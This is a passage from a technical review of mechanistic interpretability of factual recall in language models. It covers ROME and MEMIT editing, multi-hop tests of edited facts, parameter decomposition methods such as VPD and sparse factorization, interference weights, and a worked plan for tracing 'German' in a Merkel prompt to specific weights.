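For about a third of the facts, the researchers could also combine the beginning of one path with the end of the other. Their search doesn't try every combination of layers, so there are probably more paths than they found.

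The finished vector at the end of a path was not always enough. When the researchers gave the later layers this vector but filled all the earlier layers with activations from the other prompt, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. So other positions often seem to need information from the subject's vector before it is complete.

These results could explain why a fact can seem to be stored in one place but be editable in another. Suppose that recalling "German" requires layers 2, 4 and 8. An edit to layer 4 can change the answer because the computation has to pass through that layer, even if the knowledge is mostly in layer 8. Hochman and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They also conclude that models store facts in a distributed way, but their evidence is stronger for distributed computation than for distributed storage. A layer can be necessary without storing anything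 about Merkel's mother tongue, for example because it combines "Angela" with "Merkel" or converts the vector into a form that the next layer can use.

They also acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative paths without intervention. The paths could be leftovers from training that work only because the experiment forces the model to use them. Their location also depends on the test. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own vector instead of activations for Bill Gates, the average length of the alternative paths in Llama hardly changed (8.99 layers instead of 9.47), but they ended almost four layers later, at layer 17.73. The number of layers a fact needs is therefore a more reliable result than the position of those layers.

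Other evidence also suggests that related knowledge can be in different places. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to general rules in GPT-J. The effects were strongest in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for specific instances of it.

### Does an edit replace the old fact?

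Changing one matrix can be enough to change a model's answer, even if the model has several paths to the fact. When a component is removed, other components can fill the gap, whereas ROME adds a new signal that can outweigh the others. ROME leaves the weights of all other layers unchanged. The search for $v^*$ requires only that the model give the new answer, not that the edited layer stored the old one.

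Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured the strength of the new signal. In GPT-2 xl, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it usually did to the old one. The average probability of the answer rose from 4.5% for the original facts to 87% for the edited ones. Later attention layers amplified the new signal, while the later MLP layers mostly behaved as they had before the edit.

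To test whether the old facts were still there, the researchers trained a mask that sets some of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits, then applied it to edits that were not in the training set. They did this for ROME and for MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers. The table shows how often the model again ranked the original answer above the new one.

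| Model | After ROME | After ROME, with the mask | After MEMIT | After MEMIT, with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 0.2% | 82% | 7.2% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 79% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7% | 68% | 0.0% | 70% |

The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the matrix. Since a single mask can undo edits to many unrelated facts, these edits must depend partly on the same weights. ROME's success rate on new edits fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was kept in place during editing.

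The new facts in the test belonged to the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may have learned to favor common answers to such questions. But old facts can also return without any further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found prompts that make an edited model give its original answer again, and traced this partly to attention heads in later layers that bring the old information to the last position.

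Overriding is therefore the best explanation for why edits succeed in so many layers, and it is compatible with distributed storage. ROME replaces what the edited layer contributed at "Merkel", so if the old answer is still present after the edit, other layers must be able to supply at least part of it.

### Edits that don't carry over

A stored fact should also be available for other questions that depend on it. If an edit changes the model's location for the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model should answer "Spain" when asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The question doesn't name the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to identify the building before it can use the edited fact.

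He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J and then tested the model on two-step questions (*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*). The edited fact was the first step in some questions (which building is the tallest?) and the second step in others (where is that building?).

| Edited layers | Accuracy if the first step was edited | Accuracy if the second step was edited |
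|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The choice of layer matters much more here than for direct questions. An edit to layer 5 comes too early for the second step if the model identifies the building only in layer 10. Biran and colleagues found the same timing problem with facts learned in training. Later edits helped with the second step but worked less well when direct questions were rephrased. After an edit to layer 20, the model answered 28.1% of rephrased direct questions about the second fact correctly, compared with 79.7% after an edit to layer 5. He and colleagues suspect that rewording a question changes the neuron activations more in later layers, so the activations no longer match the key.

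Copying the edit into six layers raised accuracy to 39.8% when the edited fact was the second step, but it may not have solved the timing problem. The right answer to these questions is the edited answer itself, so a model that outputs "Spain" whenever the topic comes up would also get them right. A separate test suggests that this happened. It used similar subjects that should have kept their original answers, and the share that did so fell from 76.3% with one edited layer to 17.0% with six. When the edited fact was the first step, the model had to go on from the edited answer to a different one, and the extra copies didn't help.

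Other tests of whether edits carry over have a similar weakness. *PropMEND* (2025) examined RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of an edit, and found that for 31.9% of the relevant questions, the answer appeared word for word in the edited fact. Some questions are still too hard for current methods. *SUIT* (2025) tried three editing methods on 100 edits from this benchmark, and all three scored zero on multi-step questions that began with a different subject from the edited one.

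Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found a similar gap in a newer model, Llama 3 8B. After ROME edits, the model answered 86.8% of single-step questions correctly but only 17.6% of multi-step ones. Low multi-step scores alone don't show that an edited fact is in the wrong place, because unedited models also have trouble combining facts. Before any edits, the same model answered only 27.0% of the multi-step questions correctly, presumably graded against the original facts.

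Yao and colleagues' method, CaKE, trains the model on short tasks that require the new fact at different stages of a chain of reasoning. One task states that Japan is colored green and asks about the country colored green, so the model has to identify Japan before it can use what it has learned about that country. Training on these tasks raised accuracy to 57.3% on multi-step questions and 90.6% on single-step questions.

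## Which weights carry the concept through the forward pass?

A ROME edit can make a model answer "English" without changing the weights that normally produce "German". Those weights are also harder to find than the right layer or head, because every matrix is used in every forward pass (one run of the network from prompt to prediction). Even in a small transformer with 768 dimensions, the first matrix of an MLP layer has about 2.4 million weights. The same matrix processes "Merkel", code and soup recipes, and presumably only some of its weights matter for each.

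### Splitting a matrix into pieces

One can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has a reading direction $v_c$ and a writing direction $u_c$:

$$W = \sum_c v_c^{\top} u_c, \qquad xW = \sum_c (x \cdot v_c)\, u_c$$

The dot product $x \cdot v_c$ measures how far the input extends along the reading direction, and the piece adds its writing direction in proportion. If the input is at right angles to $v_c$, the dot product is zero and the piece adds nothing. For example,

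$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(3, 0)$ has a dot product of 3 with the first reading direction and 0 with the second. The output, $(0, 6)$, comes entirely from the first piece, so deleting the second piece would not change it. A piece can also have no effect because of a later nonlinearity, for instance if it feeds a neuron that stays below its threshold.

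There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, the second matrix of an MLP layer already splits into one piece per neuron. The hard part is finding a split that matches how the model uses its weights.

### Searching for the pieces a model uses

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed at Goodfire, an interpretability company. VPD builds on two earlier methods. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), each component took up as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) instead used rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and tested them by removing random combinations. VPD also searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

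The pieces have to add up to the original matrix, apart from a remainder that training keeps small. A second network then estimates each piece's causal importance $g_c$ at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each piece by a mask $m_c$:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, v_c^{\top} u_c, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. If a piece has an importance of 0, changing its strength to any value between 0 and 1 should leave the model's predictions the same. Training lowers the importances so that each token requires as few pieces as possible, while penalizing any change in the predictions. Some of the masks that set these strengths are random. An optimizer adjusts the others step by step to make the predictions as wrong as it can.

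It isn't enough to switch off all the supposedly unimportant pieces together, as two invented pairs of pieces show. Suppose "German" leads "English" by 2 logits. Pieces A and B are backups that send the same signal, and a later layer passes on only the stronger copy. Pieces C and D cancel out, because C adds 4 logits to "English" and D subtracts 4.

| Removed | Lead of "German" with the backups A and B | Lead of "German" with the opposites C and D |
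|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Only A or only C | 2 | 6 |
| Only B or only D | 2 | −2 |
| Both | −1 | 2 |

The model can do without either backup, A or B, as long as it keeps the other, and removing D alone makes it answer "English". We would miss this if we only removed both pieces of a pair at once, because the backups would look indispensable and the opposites irrelevant. Only removing one piece at a time is no better, because A and B would both look useless.

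VPD requires the predictions to hold when any combination of the pieces it rates as unimportant is removed. It therefore has to rate both C and D as important, and Bushnaq and colleagues use this case to justify the rule. But it needs to keep only one of A and B, so a piece with an importance of zero can be a spare that could produce "German" by itself.

The rule also excludes decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition could contain one piece for every text in the training data, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that text. With only the piece for the current text switched on, it would match the model's output perfectly, but it would have no relation to how the model works. Switching on some of the other pieces would ruin its output.

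VPD seems to avoid creating unnecessary pieces. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces as the number available ranged from half to four times the usual amount. In transcoders, which approximate MLP layers with sparse features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

Finally, each piece should be simple. Having rank one helps, but doesn't guarantee it, because two unrelated pieces with the same writing direction add up to another rank-one piece:

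$$v_1^{\top} u + v_2^{\top} u = (v_1 + v_2)^{\top} u$$

VPD therefore penalizes pieces that are needed on many tokens, and the penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens. Ignoring constants, the penalty is $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ for one piece needed on 200 tokens, but $2 \times 100 \log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$ for two pieces needed on 100 tokens each, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that this is the best measure of simplicity, and some of their pieces still seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

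### Taking apart a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, a token needed 205 of these, or about 2%. They did not decompose the embedding and unembedding matrices.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

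| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

So a model that uses only the pieces VPD rates as important is noticeably worse than the original. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, but 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces are therefore vital to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could withstand more. They wouldn't require complete robustness, because a thorough enough search can add up small amounts of noise from many unused pieces.

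#### One computation across several heads

Attention is where weight pieces offer something that individual heads don't. If $v_c$ and $u_c$ belong to the query matrix and $v_{c'}$ and $u_{c'}$ to the key matrix, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum over pairs of pieces (leaving out scaling and the adjustment for distance):

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(x_j \cdot v_{c'})$$

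For a given head, only the part of each writing direction that belongs to that head counts.

In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. VPD identified one query piece and one key piece behind this behavior. Both are needed on almost every token and have substantial weights in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing other query pieces made no visible difference. The heads mostly seem to read different information from the recent tokens, but the evidence for this is weak.

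Another query piece in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects the output only after "it" or "there", as in "there is", because only those words activate the key pieces that match it. The piece is just as active on "she is", but the model doesn't need it there. A strong response from a piece therefore doesn't show that the model needs those weights.

#### From "princess" to "her"

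One of the prompts that Bushnaq and colleagues traced is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, although it has not read that word yet. The trace contains 150 pieces, and the two that raised "her" the most were at the end of two different paths:

1. At "princess", pieces of the first MLP layer turn the word's embedding into a signal that seems to stand for "female". Attention in the fourth layer carries the signal to "lost", where it raises "her". The attention comes from a general habit of looking at the previous token.
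2. At "lost", pieces of the first and third MLP layers detect a verb and raise pronouns.

This resembles the additive account of factual recall, in which the subject and the relation each contribute to the right answer. Removing the attention piece at the end of the first path changed the original model's top prediction to "his".

Six pieces from these two paths are enough to predict "her" with everything else switched off, at a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the original model. But the researchers found combinations among the remaining pieces that lowered the probability below 0.0005. The six pieces raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress other words that the rest of the model might make more likely. Even with all 150 pieces protected, the probability fell to 0.443, so the longer list is also incomplete.

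Switching off everything outside a traced circuit can give misleading results. For example, after "< u , v", the original model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention output pieces in the second layer at "v" lowers this to 0.015. But removing the same pieces from the traced circuit, with all pieces outside it off, leaves the probability at nearly 1.

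Bushnaq and colleagues also traced "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 pieces in the first trace, 95 reappeared at the same positions. They again reduced the trace to six pieces. When they ran the princess prompt with those six, the model predicted "his". The model seems to default to the male pronoun unless the signal from "princess" overrides it.

#### Editing one piece by hand

The researchers also changed the model's behavior by editing one piece. Six pieces in the third MLP layer responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. Replacing the writing direction of one of these six with the unembedding direction for "o" made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

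The edit took effect mainly where the piece was supposed to be active, which supports the interpretation of the reading direction. But the other five pieces kept their old weights, so the new signal probably overrides them, much as a ROME edit overrides a stored fact. A conventional method that trained a small change to the same matrix on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10 examples, it did better near emoticons and worse in other text. The researchers say they chose this behavior because it seemed easy to isolate.

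#### The gap to large models

Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as this model, and today's leading models are much larger still. None of the prompts that Bushnaq and colleagues traced required a fact about a particular person. In Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the team expects the method to need further changes before it works on larger models. The traces show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, but they don't give the rule for combining the pieces, so one couldn't compute the model's output from them.

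Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into interpretable components, but it now concentrates more on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Pieces with few connections

A cheaper approach is to look for pieces that have few connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, approximate a matrix as the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

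$$W \approx AB = \sum_i a_i\, b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is a column of $A$, and $b_i$ is a row of $B$. Each piece reads only some of the input's coordinates and writes to only some of the output's. The method fits $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the matrix's output on a small sample of activations, without training a second network to choose pieces for each input. A variant uses only the weights.

The researchers rank the model's pieces by their estimated effect on a behavior, using one set of prompts, then test the ranking on another set. They test whether the top pieces are sufficient by setting all the others to their average activations, and whether the top pieces are necessary by setting only those to their averages.

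On one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, sparse factorization came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of data, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. Sparse factorization also needed fewer connections to reproduce or disrupt the model's behavior on four tasks. The original version of VPD never matched the model closely enough for a fair comparison, which suggests it is hard to apply to a single matrix of another model.

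Counting connections favors a method that builds in sparsity. As a control, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix exactly into dense pieces, once with singular value decomposition and once with random directions. Both splits needed more connections than the sparse one, so factorization alone doesn't explain the result. It's less clear that a piece with few connections to the residual stream is a simpler unit of computation, because the residual stream's individual coordinates have no special status.

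The method also works on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model 400 times as large as the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But the researchers replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 small. There the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90, which further training of the nonzero weights reduced to 3.44. Because that training changed the weights, the pieces now describe a model similar to GPT-2 small rather than exactly the original.

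One test on the prompt "The opposite of up is" used a piece's reading direction to make a small edit that raised the probability of "down" relative to "left". This edit affected seven unrelated prompts less than an edit based on a random piece did. An edit that used the prompt's own activation as the reading direction, roughly as ROME does, had even fewer side effects. An edit can therefore have few side effects without a good decomposition, so having few side effects is weak evidence that the edit used the right piece.

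### Weights that are only noise

Some weights may look important even though they are of no use to the model. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) looks for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It calculates the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others and on the output. These effects, about 331 million in total, are called virtual weights because they are products of the model's actual matrices. The OV table that links "Eiffel" to "Paris" is an example.

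When this model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the last token it has read is "IN". The largest direct link from "IN" to an output token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The link is a side effect of representing many tokens in only 256 dimensions. It can persist because other parts of the network outweigh its effect on the output.

To separate useful weights from such interference, the researchers measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when one removes it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

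$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the amounts the weight adds to the logits, and $\text{Var}_p$ is their variance under the model's output probabilities. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.3, the effectiveness is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If the probability is 0.00001, the effectiveness is about 0.00002. The link from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN", and was harmful on average.

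The size of a virtual weight did not reliably indicate how useful it was. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand. For one that mostly responded to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights involved Arabic script and were useless or harmful. A stored fact read directly from a model's weights, such as a large entry in the row for "Merkel" in a head's OV table, may therefore be one the model never uses.

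Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, but the remaining weights were still too numerous to give a short description of the model. The researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the virtual weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that a different choice of units would give a simpler description. They also expect similar interference between the pieces that VPD finds.

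### Are ordinary neurons enough?

The simplest choice is to use the model's own neurons, which requires no decomposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Part of the argument is about InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. After architectural changes that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

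Cammarata also offers an explanation for why many neurons each seem to have several unrelated functions. During training, a neuron can extend from one meaning to a related one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two arbitrary patterns. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the essay's estimate of how many neurons have one main function depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single function.

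A neuron can have a clear meaning without being specific to one fact. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that adds "German" for Angela Merkel might also add it for Goethe. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So looking at neurons could help us understand how a model recalls "German" even if no small group of them stores the fact that Merkel is German.

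Evidence also suggests that neurons are practical units for tracing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to examine models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

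The main objection is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and measured how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. That limit comes from a test by Tigges and colleagues, in which keeping about 7.8% of the neurons in the selected expert modules of one Qwen model raised its loss by that amount. Across 23 open models, the required share fell as models got larger, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

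This means that a full explanation of one prediction may get longer as models grow. It doesn't refute Cammarata's claim, because a model can use thousands of neurons that are each easy to interpret. Neurons are found only in the MLP layers, so finding which weights make a head attend to "Merkel" still requires splitting the attention matrices in some other way.

### Tracing "German" to its weights

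One could combine these methods with those for activations to trace the Merkel prompt:

1. Choose contrast prompts. "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" changes the person, and "The home country of Angela Merkel is" changes the relation. The names should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. It's also worth trying an invented German-sounding name, such as "Sabine Hoffmeier". If the model answers "German" to that too, it may be guessing from the name, in which case there might be no fact about Merkel to find. This step establishes what the model can do and which difference the later steps have to explain.

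2. Read the activations with a lens. Apply the Jacobian lens at "Merkel" and at "is" in every layer of both the Merkel and the Gates prompt, and note where "Germany", "German" or "language" appears only for Merkel. The result is a list of places where a concept is readable. Whether the model uses the concept there is still open.

3. Patch activations between the Merkel and Gates runs in both directions, then do the same for the two relations. This identifies the positions and layers that make the difference between the two answers in each pair.

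4. Attribute the difference to components, using direct logit attribution at "is" and an attribution graph or path patching to get back to "Merkel". At this point, one should be able to tell whether a head delivered "German" or an MLP layer at "is" produced it from information about Merkel.

5. Split the matrices of those components into pieces. For an MLP layer, the neurons are the easiest place to start, while an attention head requires a method such as VPD or sparse factorization. If $d$ is the direction that the next component reads, or the difference between the unembedding columns for "German" and "English", each piece contributes
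$$(x \cdot v_c)\,(u_c \cdot d).$$
The ranking shows which weights contributed most on this prompt, given this way of splitting the matrix. If the remainder contributes a lot as well, the split has missed something.

6. Remove the top pieces, one at a time and all together. Then keep them and remove different combinations of the others. As a matched control, remove the same number of pieces from the same matrix that are about equally active on the prompt. If only the top pieces affect "German", the model needs them for this answer, and the damage doesn't come merely from disturbing the layer. If "German" also survives the most damaging combination of other removals that a search can find, the top pieces are close to a complete account of that matrix's role. When removing the top pieces has no effect, the model may have a backup path, so the test can't prove that they are irrelevant.

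7. Test the same pieces on held-out prompts, without choosing new ones. These should include rephrased questions about Merkel's language, other facts about her, other German speakers, and people with other native languages, such as Pietro Mennea. If removing the pieces damages only answers about Merkel's language, they carry that particular fact. If the model also forgets her profession, they probably help to identify her. Damage to the answers for other German speakers would suggest that the pieces carry the concept "German", and damage to the answer "Italian" for Mennea that they carry the relation "mother tongue".
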